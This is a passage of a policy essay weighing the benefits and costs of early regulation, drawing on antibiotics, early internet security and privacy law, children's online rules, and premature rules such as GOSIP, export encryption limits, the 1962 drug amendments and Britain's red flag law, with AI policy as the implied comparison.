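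Many people die because they can't get antibiotics. A 2016 analysis in *The Lancet* estimated that antibiotics could prevent about 445,000 deaths from pneumonia among young children each year. The GRAM project estimates that better care for infections and wider access to antibiotics would save 92 million lives between 2025 and 2050, more than twice the number it expects resistance to kill directly.

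The case for strict prescription laws is weaker where people can't easily reach a doctor. In a city with plenty of doctors, a law may only stop people from taking antibiotics for colds. But a shopkeeper may be the only person who can supply the drug that would save a child with pneumonia in a village a day's walk from a clinic. Enforcing the law there could cause more deaths than it prevents, unless health workers other than doctors are allowed to prescribe. Bans on using antibiotics to make livestock grow faster don't carry this risk, because they don't deny treatment to any patient.

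### Which resistance an early rule could have delayed

No rule could have done much about penicillin-resistant staphylococci. They were already present when doctors began using penicillin, and they spread through hospitals, where doctors supervised treatment. Slowing them greatly would have required withholding the drug from people who needed it. Better hygiene and more careful prescribing in hospitals might have delayed their spread by a few years.

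Later cuts in use failed to reverse resistance to sulphonamides and trimethoprim, but the model suggests that fewer unnecessary prescriptions at the start would have slowed its rise, probably by years rather than decades. Nobody has tested this directly, because all the trials began after resistance was common.

Farm drugs were the best candidates for an early rule. A government can stop a feed additive at the factory or the border, and farmers can use cleaner barns and later weaning instead. Europe could have avoided much of the vancomycin resistance in its livestock by never allowing avoparcin, and the United States could probably have postponed resistant *Campylobacter* by following Australia in not approving fluoroquinolones for livestock. Both gains would have been modest compared with the total burden of resistance, most of which comes from treating people.

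For a 1977 American ban on growth promoters that matter in human medicine, the rough probabilities that each of the five links would have held are 90% for knowledge, 75% for obedience, 90% for substitutes, 70% for a net benefit and 30% for politics. Obedience is less likely than for lead or CFCs because farmers could have relabelled growth promotion as disease prevention, as some did in Europe. If the links were independent, the chance that all five held would be about 13%, or about 43% without the political obstacle. The FDA had the legal power that the Public Health Service lacked in 1925, but it still needed Congress to let it act.

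## The early internet: whether early rules would have met the harms that came

American lawmakers who looked at the internet in the 1980s had no specific target for rules, unlike the FDA, which knew in 1977 which products it wanted farmers to stop using. In late 1988 the internet linked about 60,000 computers, nearly all its users were researchers, and commercial use had barely begun. People now most often blame the lack of early rules for weak security, misuse of personal data and damage to children's mental health. These harms had different causes and came to light at different times, so a rule against one would have done little about the others.

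### The security warnings of 1976 and 1988

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that early action could have made the internet secure. According to the report, researchers called for better security in 1976, a runaway program showed the danger in 1988, and officials dealt with individual incidents until the flaws were locked in.

The 1976 warning is less relevant than that account suggests. It comes from a survey of operating systems that Theodore Linden wrote at the National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory. Linden mentioned 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, but explained that most were simple frauds by employees, such as a clerk entering false data so that cheques went to a dummy company. These frauds had not exploited weaknesses in operating systems, so a law based on the crimes of 1974 would have tightened bookkeeping. Linden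 knew that operating systems had weaknesses and expected them to matter more in future. Linden proposed dividing software into small compartments, each with access only to what it needed, but warned that many colleagues would disagree.

The internet's designers thought about attackers. David Clark, an MIT scientist who helped design the network, recalled in an interview that they knew about untrustworthy people but "thought we could exclude them" (quoted in Bibliobytes' *Internet of Crime?*, 2015). That belief stopped being reasonable when the network grew beyond universities and government laboratories and opened to everybody.

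In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *The California Report* says it affected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. But nobody counted the infected machines, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. Newspapers reported about 6,000, or 10% of the network, apparently because MIT thought 10% of its own machines were infected. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000, or about 2–5%. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told the auditors that a slightly different program could have erased them.

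The worm got into computers in four ways. It used a testing feature in a mail program that let outsiders send commands, and a flaw in a program for looking up other users. It also guessed weak passwords. Once inside one machine, it spread to others that accepted users from that machine without a password. All four weaknesses were in the connected computers or the habits of the people who ran them, rather than in the network that carried the worm between them.

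The argument about lock-in is weaker for software flaws, because people can repair software on individual computers. Programmers at Berkeley posted repairs within about a day, and most sites were clear of the worm by the second evening. But more than a month later, several manufacturers had still not supplied the repairs. Intruders then broke into several sites through another flaw, for which Berkeley had sent out a repair in October. Staff at one site had repaired many of their computers but not the one the intruders entered, and staff at another were still waiting for the manufacturer's repair.

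Some lasting weaknesses do come from the network's own rules. Email was designed without a check on the sender's identity, and the system that directs traffic between networks, introduced in 1989, originally accepted each network's claims about which addresses it served without checking them. Changing either means getting thousands of independent operators to change together, so the argument about lock-in is much stronger here.

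### What insecurity costs

*The California Report* puts the cost of the missed opportunity at 0.9–4.1% of American GDP a year in losses to consumers. It cites the US standards agency, NIST, whose figures come from *Cybercrime Losses* (Thomas, 2020), a paper by one of the agency's economists. *Cybercrime Losses* estimates that cybercrime cost American businesses, not consumers, between $168 billion and $770 billion in 2016.

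The data came from a government survey for 2005. Officials wrote to 36,000 businesses and 8,079 replied. For the low figure, Thomas assumed that the businesses that did not reply had lost nothing, and for the high figure, that they had lost as much on average as those that did. The low figure is therefore about 22% of the high one, which is almost exactly the response rate. The range is wide mainly because the losses of the businesses that did not reply are unknown. In a simulation that varied the assumptions, 90% of the results were below 2.5% of GDP.

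Thomas thinks the true loss could be higher than the estimates, because the calculation doesn't account for the digital economy more than doubling between 2005 and 2016. But the survey also counted embezzlement and fraud by computer, including crimes by employees authorized to use the system, which a more secure network would not have stopped. The estimate is fair evidence that cybercrime is expensive, but it can't show how much of the expense an early rule would have avoided. One sentence earlier, *The California Report* puts the annual cost of the missed opportunity at "millions of dollars", which is at least a thousand times smaller.

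### Whether a security rule was the missing piece

The US government set a security standard early. In 1983 the Defense Department published the Orange Book, which graded operating systems from C1, the lowest useful grade, up to A1. Its planners expected manufacturers to start with the lower grades and move up quickly, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). The higher grades required controls that stop a user from passing secret information to someone without clearance. Businesses did not want these controls, and the government was too small a customer to change what manufacturers built. By 1990 only two general-purpose systems had reached the fourth grade, B2, or higher.

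A less ambitious policy, issued in 1987, required agencies that handled national security information to use systems graded C2 or higher. It worked better because most large manufacturers submitted their standard products for evaluation. But when independent researchers began looking for flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, products that had passed government evaluation did no better than others. In 2014 the American evaluation scheme concluded that broad reviews of operating systems were not worth their cost. Lipner, who had reviewed drafts of the standard, thinks its drawbacks outweighed its benefits, although it may have encouraged manufacturers to include basic access controls.

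The Orange Book was a condition for selling to the government, so it doesn't count as an early rule here. But the experts who wrote it would probably also have written any security law of the 1980s. They were thinking about spies and classified files, while the worst later damage came from criminals who exploited programming mistakes in ordinary software.

Buyers gave manufacturers little reason to improve security. A 1991 study by the National Academies found that corporate security staff spent most of their time on employees who misused their authorized access. Customers chose computers for speed and ease of use, and few had suffered an outside attack. Export limits on encryption also discouraged companies from building it into their main products.

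The warnings were much more specific by May 1998, when seven hackers from a Boston group called L0pht testified to the Senate. Their central point, according to *A disaster foretold* (Timberg, 2015), was that companies had no reason to care about security because failure cost them nothing. Some of the flaws the group found would have cost little to fix. For example, Microsoft Windows accepted passwords of 14 characters but stored them as two halves of seven. If each character is one of 36 letters and digits, guessing all 14 together could take up to 36¹⁴, or about 6 × 10²¹, attempts. Guessing each half separately takes at most 2 × 36⁷, or about 160 billion, which is roughly 40 billion times fewer.

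No lawmaker could have foreseen that programmer's mistake, but a law could have changed who paid for such mistakes. Manufacturers largely avoided liability through the contracts that users accept before installing a program. Two legal scholars quoted in CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* found that no court had ever treated a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence.

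The European Union has now adopted the kind of rule that the events of 1988 suggested. Its Cyber Resilience Act became law in December 2024 and makes manufacturers responsible for handling flaws for as long as a product is in service, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, and a fuller one within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The rest of the law applies from December 2027. A simpler duty to repair known flaws promptly would have made sense in 1990, since GAO's auditors had just documented the delays, but GAO recommended only a committee to coordinate security across the network.

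### Privacy law in Europe and the United States

Officials foresaw the misuse of personal data. The 1973 US report on computerised records set out the principles that people should know what an organisation holds about them, be able to correct it, and have a say in any new use of it. Congress applied these principles to federal agencies in 1974, but not to companies in general.

The EU's 1995 directive applied similar principles to almost every organisation. A company needed a legal ground for using personal data, had to tell people about it, and answered to an independent regulator. It could not send data to countries with inadequate protection. The Clinton administration preferred self-regulation. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) checked American websites against four standards: notice, choice, access and security. Only 20% of a random sample met all four at least in part, compared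 with 42% of the most popular sites. The commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a privacy law. Congress did not pass one, and a new FTC chairman dropped the request in 2001.

The stricter European law did not clearly produce better results. In 2003 the European Commission found that regulators were short of resources and that companies' compliance was very patchy. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica later obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, about 2.7 million of them in the EU. The British regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed. The US FTC obtained $5 billion using its general powers and an earlier settlement with the company, so large penalties may matter as much as strict rules.

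Comparing identity theft rates in the United States and Europe would not show whether the directive helped. American lenders have long treated a Social Security number as proof of identity, which makes stolen records unusually valuable to criminals, so Europe might have had less identity theft even without the directive.

### What privacy rules cost and what they prevented

The best evidence on the drawbacks of early privacy rules comes from advertising. *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011), by the economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker, used survey responses from 3.3 million people across 9,596 campaigns that chose at random who saw an advertisement. After European countries restricted online tracking under a 2002 directive, advertisements there became about 65% less effective, relative to those elsewhere, at getting people to say they would buy the product. Europeans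 who visited foreign sites responded much as before, which suggests that the laws caused the drop.

The loss was greatest on general sites such as news pages. A site about cars can show car advertisements without knowing anything about its readers, but a newspaper can't do this as easily. An American privacy law in 2000 would therefore probably have cost free news sites more than specialised ones. The survey measured intentions to buy rather than sales, so the loss of revenue may have been smaller than 65%.

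Data breach notification laws, a narrower kind of rule, had a modest benefit. In 2003 California became the first state to require companies to tell people when their data was breached, and most other states followed within a few years. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used these different dates as a natural experiment and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They cite an estimate that breaches cause at most 35% of known identity thefts, so the laws probably reduced the total by no more than about 2%. The study measured identity theft by complaints to the FTC, and breach notices might have prompted more people to complain, which would hide part of the benefit.

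Studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, have mostly found costs:

- Apps: Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store. About a third disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by half.
- Investment: Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the number of venture capital deals for technology firms in the EU fell by about a quarter relative to the United States in the short run.
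- Concentration: Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% in the first week. They mostly dropped small ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, to the advantage of Google and Facebook. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018.

These losses are serious, but the studies do not measure the value of privacy itself. If an app disappears because its business was selling users' locations, the studies' estimates include the loss to its users but not the gain to the people it would have tracked. Janssen and colleagues estimate that in the long run, the missing apps would reduce the benefit users get from the store by about a third, but this does not show whether people would be better off overall.

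There is also some evidence of benefits. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that the GDPR reduced the number of consumers one data company could observe on travel websites by about 12.5%, so a fair number of people used their new right to refuse. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users, which gave researchers a rare chance to measure prevented harm. Bo Bian and colleagues estimate that, after the change, a 10% larger share of iPhone users in an American zip code led to about 3% fewer complaints of financial fraud. Apple made this change by choice, but a law could require the same thing.

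### Section 230 and the children's privacy law

In 1996 Congress, worried about pornography, made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down most of that rule a year later because it also restricted adults' speech. The same law contained Section 230, which survived. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, and protects sites that remove material in good faith. Congress wanted to reverse a 1995 court decision that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Under that decision, a company could reduce its legal risk by not moderating.

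Section 230 probably contributed to some harms, including harassment and fraud, because a victim usually can't sue a site that ignores complaints. It is a less convincing explanation for damage to teenagers' mental health. Since 2000, EU law has protected a site that hosts users' posts only if it removes illegal material once it knows about it. The same platforms still spread in the EU, with much the same features, and the rule doesn't cover legal material such as the holiday photographs that teenagers compare their own lives with.

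In 1998, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. It applies to sites aimed at children and to sites whose operators know that a user is under 13. An early draft also gave some protection to teenagers up to 16, but Congress dropped that provision. Many platforms responded to the law by banning children under 13 and asking users for their date of birth, which children could easily make up. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, 55% of parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account. Most of those parents had known about the account from the start, and most had helped create it.

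COPPA was therefore an early rule that was poorly obeyed. It also targeted data collection, the danger people understood in 1998. Facebook did not exist until 2004, and nobody in Congress was considering how a feed of other people's posts might affect a 14-year-old.

### How much harm social media does

Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, which created the best natural experiment on its effect on students' mental health. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared students' answers to a health survey before and after Facebook reached their college. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical effect of losing a job. The effect was larger for the students most likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

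Other research gives less reason for concern. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments on social media found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero.

These results are closer together than they appear in public debate. A factor that accounts for 0.4% of the variation has a correlation of about 0.06 with well-being. A teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average would therefore be about 0.06 standard deviations less happy, which is close to the Facebook estimate. Changes were similar in size in experiments that paid adults to leave Facebook. Hunt Allcott and colleagues measured an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations after people left for four weeks in 2018, and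 0.06 in a larger study in 2020.

A small average effect can still harm many people in a large population. If mental health follows a bell curve and 5% of students are ill enough to need treatment, a decline of 0.085 standard deviations would raise that share to about 5.9%, or 9,000 more students in every million. Whether such a decline happened among children is less certain. The Facebook study covered college students at a time before most people had smartphones and before the site had a "like" button. Today's platforms could be more or less harmful, and the correlations from surveys of teenagers can't establish whether the unhappiness or the heavy use came first.

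### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Australia has the strictest rule so far. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone under 16 from holding an account, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government says platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. That is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 16, so many must have been duplicates or inactive. Journalists soon found teenagers who had got past the age checks, and anyone can still watch YouTube without logging in.

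The number of closed accounts measures how far companies complied, not whether children are healthier. The law took effect nationwide on the same day, so researchers can't compare one state with another. They could compare teenagers just below 16 with those just above, but friends of different ages use the same platforms, so banning the younger ones would also affect the older ones. A comparison with New Zealand avoids that problem but is reliable only if the two countries would have changed in the same way without the law.

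US states secured new safeguards for children through a 2026 settlement with Meta rather than a new law. Meta also urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt some of the same standards. Huamani and Ortutay point out that Meta bought Instagram in 2012 but did not introduce special accounts for teenagers until 2024. Those accounts required no new technology, so Meta could have offered something similar years earlier. But the settlement did not establish that Meta's products caused illness, and the benefits of the safeguards are still uncertain.

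### FOSTA

In 2018 Congress made its first major exception to Section 230. The law, FOSTA, let states and victims take legal action against websites over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a site with intent to promote prostitution. Craigslist closed its personal ads before the president signed the bill.

The law seems to have achieved little of what Congress wanted. Federal agents used older laws to shut down Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, five days before FOSTA was signed. Congressional auditors found that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once by March 2021, and that the market had scattered to new sites, many of them abroad, where investigators had more trouble getting evidence.

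FOSTA may also have put sex workers in danger, because many had used the closed sites to screen clients. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, an advocacy group, about a third of those who worked online reported more violence from clients after the law. But the group surveyed only about 100 such workers and did not choose them at random. Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp estimated that Craigslist's section for erotic services had reduced murders of women by 10–17% in the cities where it opened. Their estimate is hard to believe, because an earlier national study found that sex workers made up only about 3% of murdered women. FOSTA probably did some harm and prevented little trafficking, but nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect.

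Online sex advertisements were about two decades old when FOSTA passed, so it was not an early rule. Lawmakers had plenty of time to learn about the market, but the law they wrote pushed it out of sight. This is evidence against the idea that waiting leads to well-designed rules.

### Whether light rules built the American internet industry

People who oppose early rules often argue that American internet companies lead the world because Congress left them alone. The legal scholar Anupam Chander makes the most detailed case in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), crediting Section 230, generous copyright rules and weak privacy law. European and Asian companies faced legal risks that discouraged sites built on users' posts.

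There is some good evidence that liability matters to investors. In 2008 an American appeals court ruled that a cable company did not infringe copyright by storing programmes for its customers on remote computers. The economist Josh Lerner found that venture capital investment in cloud computing firms then grew faster in America than in Europe, and he put the extra investment at between $728 million and $1.3 billion over two and a half years. YouTube and Wikipedia would have been much riskier to start if any user's post could have led to a lawsuit against them.

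The argument is weaker as an explanation of the whole industry. Amazon, Yahoo and eBay began before Section 230 became law. The United States also had most of the world's venture capital, leading research universities, a huge market with one main language, and a network the government had paid to build. Europe had fallen behind in personal computers and packaged software in the 1980s, before its privacy directive existed. China built internet companies of comparable size under far heavier political control, although it kept many American competitors out.

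These rules also affected different firms. Section 230 mattered most to sites that publish users' posts, and weak privacy law mattered most to companies that depend on targeted advertising. A duty to repair software flaws would have raised costs for software makers, but probably not by enough to stop people from buying computers. Even a privacy law that cut investment by a quarter would have done less immediate damage than the dot-com crash, after which American venture investment fell by about four-fifths in three years. The industry recovered from the crash, but the permanent cost of a law would have added up over time.

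Light rules also shaped the industry in ways that are now hard to undo. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, blame the lack of rules for search engines, app stores and data brokers for today's concentrated markets and widespread tracking. However, the GDPR studies found that a strict privacy law at first strengthened the largest companies. The market was less concentrated in 2000, and a law passed then might have kept it that way or might have favoured the firms that could afford the most lawyers.

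### The five links for each harm

The table gives rough estimates of the chance that each link would have held for a plausible American rule. The rule for children would have required websites to protect teenagers' mental health, and Congress could have added it to COPPA.

| Link | Duty to repair known software flaws, 1990 | General privacy law, 2000 | Duty to protect teenagers' mental health, 1998 |
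|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 85% | 90% | 10% |
| Politics | 20% | 35% | 40% |
| Obedience | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Substitute | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Net benefit | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| All five, if independent | 8% | 10% | under 1% |
| All except politics | 38% | 29% | 2% |

Programmers could usually replace insecure software with a repaired version. The main obstacle to a security law was that few people outside the field saw a need for one. The FTC's request gave Congress a real opportunity to pass privacy rules, but Europe's experience suggests that many firms would have ignored them unless the penalties were large. Advertising by topic could have replaced much of the tracking.

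Early lawmakers would not have known enough to write the rule for teenagers, and waiting would have helped less than one might expect. By 2015 there was more reason to suspect harm, but in a poll from that year cited by CSIS, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. Opinion has since turned against the companies, but the two parties want to change Section 230 in opposite directions.

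Measuring the harm would have required much less foresight than preventing it. Braghieri and colleagues could study Facebook's arrival only because college health services had been surveying students since 2000, for reasons unrelated to social media. A similar survey of younger teenagers, with questions about which sites they used, would have cost little in 2006, when Facebook opened to anyone over 13.

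## What rules made too early have cost

People cite lead, CFCs, antibiotics and the internet because harm followed, so we can learn little from those cases about the damage done by acting too soon. A premature rule can favor the wrong technical standard, stay in force or have lingering effects after the reason for it has gone, delay useful products, or discourage research. Researchers have measured some of these effects fairly well, but not those of the most popular example, Britain's "red flag" law for road vehicles.

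### The wrong network standard

In the 1980s two families of protocols, the conventions computers follow to exchange data, competed to connect the world's networks. American military researchers had developed TCP/IP, which the internet still uses, and international committees were designing Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Computer makers, telephone companies and governments on three continents came to support OSI (Russell, 2013, *The Internet That Wasn't*). According to *History of Computer Communications*, an American expert committee found in 1985 that the two sides' main protocols worked in much the same way, but advised the Defense Department to move towards using only OSI's.

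The Commerce Department issued a purchasing rule called GOSIP in August 1988. From 15 August 1990, federal agencies had to specify OSI protocols when they bought network products.

By that time OSI was already in trouble. Anyone with an interest could join the committees, and each standard had to pass through four stages. Computer engineers and telephone companies disagreed about the basic design, so the committees included both versions, which made OSI larger and more complicated. Meanwhile, people were using TCP/IP. In *OSI*, a comment on Russell's history, Chiappa (2013) argues that this head start was a major reason OSI failed, because a network is more useful when it reaches more people.

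A government panel concluded in May 1994 that no single family of protocols met all federal needs. In September the standards agency, NIST, proposed ending the mandate. Medin (1994), in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, urged other engineers to write in support, expecting "special interests" to object. The change took effect in May 1995 (NIST, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2*, 1995), less than five years after the mandate began.

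There is no good estimate of how much agencies and manufacturers wasted on OSI, but the mistake did little visible damage to the internet, partly because the rule covered what agencies bought, not what they used. Many administrators kept running TCP/IP, according to a history quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (2022), a mailing-list discussion. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) also let agency heads grant waivers, and let agencies buy other protocols in addition to OSI "for the indefinite future". Elsewhere in government, the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA supported the internet throughout the 1980s, according to the Internet Hall of Fame (2015). The Commerce Secretary could also drop the requirement without asking Congress.

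GOSIP, like the Orange Book, was a condition for selling to the government, so it isn't an early rule in the strict sense. A law against running TCP/IP would have done much more harm. DARPA successfully forced its contractors to adopt TCP/IP on 1 January 1983 by ending support for the older protocol, so GOSIP doesn't show that governments always choose badly. Engineers had already built and tested TCP/IP on working networks, whereas agencies had to specify OSI before some of its standards had working products.

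### Encryption limits that outlived their purpose

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the underlying conflict between intelligence agencies that wanted to read foreign communications and businesses that wanted to protect their own. To comply with the restrictions, the designers of the web's security protocols added deliberately weak modes for export alongside the strong ones.

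Tech Monitor reported that the Council's committee wanted the government to allow exports of stronger encryption and to raise the limit periodically as technology improved. Officials relaxed the limits in several steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration removed most of the remaining limits with a new regulation, *Revisions to Encryption Items*.

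The weak modes stayed in the software. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a weakness that let an attacker exploit them even when both the browser and the website could use strong encryption. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade encryption, as did 9.6% of the million most popular sites that used encryption. Two months later researchers announced Logjam, a related weakness that affected 8.4% of the top million sites, according to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019). Many sites may have had both weaknesses, so the shares can't be added together.

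These figures measure exposure, not theft. The weak modes existed only because of the export limits, but the limits weren't the only cause of the exposure. FREAK also depended on programming errors in browsers, and operators could have switched off the weak modes at any time after 2000.

Removing the old export modes was easy once people knew about the danger. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that the share of trusted servers accepting them fell from 36.7% to 6.5% within a week, and to 1.8% a year later. The share among popular sites fell much less at first, from 9.6% to 8.5%, so a few companies with very many servers probably account for most of the early drop. Operators had kept the old modes for fifteen years to support old software, and saw no harm in it.

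A technical limit fixed in law also becomes outdated as technology improves. Encryption that was hard to break in the early 1990s was weak by 2015, and thresholds in AI laws can become outdated in a similar way.

### Medicines that came late or not at all

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug if it gave the Food and Drug Administration evidence of safety and the agency did not object in time. The drug amendments of 1962 also required evidence that the drug worked and made companies wait for the agency's approval.

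In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman estimated how much the 1962 US Drug Amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. Companies introduced about 40 drugs with new active ingredients in a typical year before the law and about 16 afterwards. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law. The prediction stayed near the old level, so he attributed almost the whole decline to the law. Even after subtracting what patients saved by not buying useless drugs, he estimated that the loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

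One reply is that the decline had begun before 1962 and also happened abroad. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American fall had been only threefold, the same research spending would have produced twice as many drugs, or about 32 a year instead of 16. By this measure, the law would have reduced the number of new drugs by about 16 a year, compared with about 24 on Peltzman's figures. But Britain also began safety reviews in the 1960s, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

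Another reply is that the fall from 40 to 16 overstates the loss to patients, because a count of new drugs gives a useless medicine the same weight as a cure. The law also required a review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 the agency had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31%) as ineffective. By contrast, Peltzman thought that few ineffective drugs had reached the market before 1962, and that doctors soon stopped prescribing those that did. Many of the products classed as ineffective were minor, though, and their share of sales was probably smaller than 31%.

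The law very probably delayed some valuable drugs and prevented others. Part of that harm was avoidable without giving up the requirement for proof. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and approval times roughly halved over the next decade.

### Golden Rice in India

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Scientists published a description of the first version in 2000, but India has never approved it for farmers to grow.

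Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014), in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life years over a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. Using an option-value model, they calculated that the feared costs of the rice would need to be at least $199 million a year to justify such a long wait. They interpret this figure as a measure of the opposition's influence.

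The calculation's weakest point is its assumption that the rice was ready and needed only permission. The 2000 version contained so little beta-carotene that scientists replaced it with a much richer one in 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued that breeding problems explain much of the later delay. In Philippine trials, an early candidate yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. When Indian scientists bred the same genetic change into Swarna, a popular local rice, the inserted DNA disrupted a gene that affects growth and left the plants pale and stunted, a defect that earlier approval could not have fixed.

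But regulation may have caused some of the breeding problems. Each genetic insertion needs its own safety file, so developers had a reason to commit to one before they knew how it would perform in the field. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, blames regulation for about ten years of delay. The Philippines provides better evidence that legal obstacles can stop a finished product. Its government approved cultivation in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

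If regulation caused half of the decade-long delay, and the benefits would have been the same each year, it would be responsible for the loss of about 700,000 life years. That is still a very large loss from a rule against a risk that nobody has demonstrated. But nobody has measured how much of the delay regulation caused, and the benefits also depend on how many families would have chosen to eat yellow rice.

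### Implants and the fear of lawsuits

The best measurement of discouraged research concerns the effect of lawsuits, not of a new regulation. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had much more money. Makers of silicone faced similar claims over breast implants. These suppliers earned little from implants, so many stopped selling materials to makers of any kind of implant.

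Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, used this shock as a natural experiment, comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants because their failures could have reduced demand directly. According to their 2019 draft, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. It also fell at American firms relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. This makes the loss of suppliers a more convincing explanation than a general loss of confidence in implants.

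In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. It did not then rise above its normal level, so some patenting was probably lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They did not subtract the benefit of fewer failed implants, so this is not the net loss.

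Gans attributes the result to a possible extension of product liability law and cites it as a reason to worry that even the prospect of regulation could delay AI. The evidence supports a narrower claim. Earlier studies, including one by Galasso and Luo, found that greater liability increased research and patenting on average, partly because firms invented safer products. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) found that lawsuits led medical device firms to launch fewer products in the affected categories but did not slow their patenting.

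Implants differed because a few large suppliers served many industries and could stop selling to implant makers without losing much revenue. Galasso and Luo think AI and robotics could develop the same weakness. A large company that sells a general-purpose input may refuse to supply small firms working in areas where harm is hard to predict, since those firms could go bankrupt and leave the supplier to pay for the harm. A liability rule can therefore do much less damage to research if it states clearly how far a supplier is responsible.

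### The red flag law

Opponents of early rules often cite Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It also required three people to operate each vehicle, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a flag to warn riders and drivers of horses. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the flag requirement to argue that AI regulators will guard against familiar dangers instead of new ones.

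Parliament passed the law in 1865, about twenty years before Karl Benz built a petrol car in Germany, so officials were not reacting to the motor car, as that account suggests. Osborne explains that the law applied to steam vehicles such as tractors, and only later to cars. The steam vehicles were heavy, damaged roads and frightened horses, so a rule for them was not absurd at the time. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, but somebody still had to walk in front.

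The law did restrict early motorists. Police in Kent stopped Walter Arnold in a car in January 1896, according to Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896*. Parliament removed the restrictions for light vehicles that November and raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

Claims about the law's effect on industry are much stronger than the evidence. Kyprianou, writing on an Open University law blog, calls the law a "crushing blow" to early carmakers. The Independent (2015) quotes a writer who thought it "effectively stopped innovation in powered road transport in Britain" for more than 25 years, but neither claim is backed by a measurement.

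A delay of about five years is plausible, since French companies were selling petrol cars by 1891 and Daimler's factory in Coventry, Britain's first large one, opened in 1896. By 1913, though, Britain was making fewer cars than France but more than Germany, which had invented the petrol car and had no such law. Incomes, roads and engineering skills clearly mattered too. Any lasting damage to the car industry looks small. The damage to steam vehicles may have been greater, since they faced the restrictions for three decades, but there is no good estimate for either.

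The Independent also reports that coach operators and railways lobbied hard for the law. This gives some support to Dickinson's view that established firms shape rules to suit themselves. Such firms also had good reason to keep this law.

### When the lack of a rule becomes locked in

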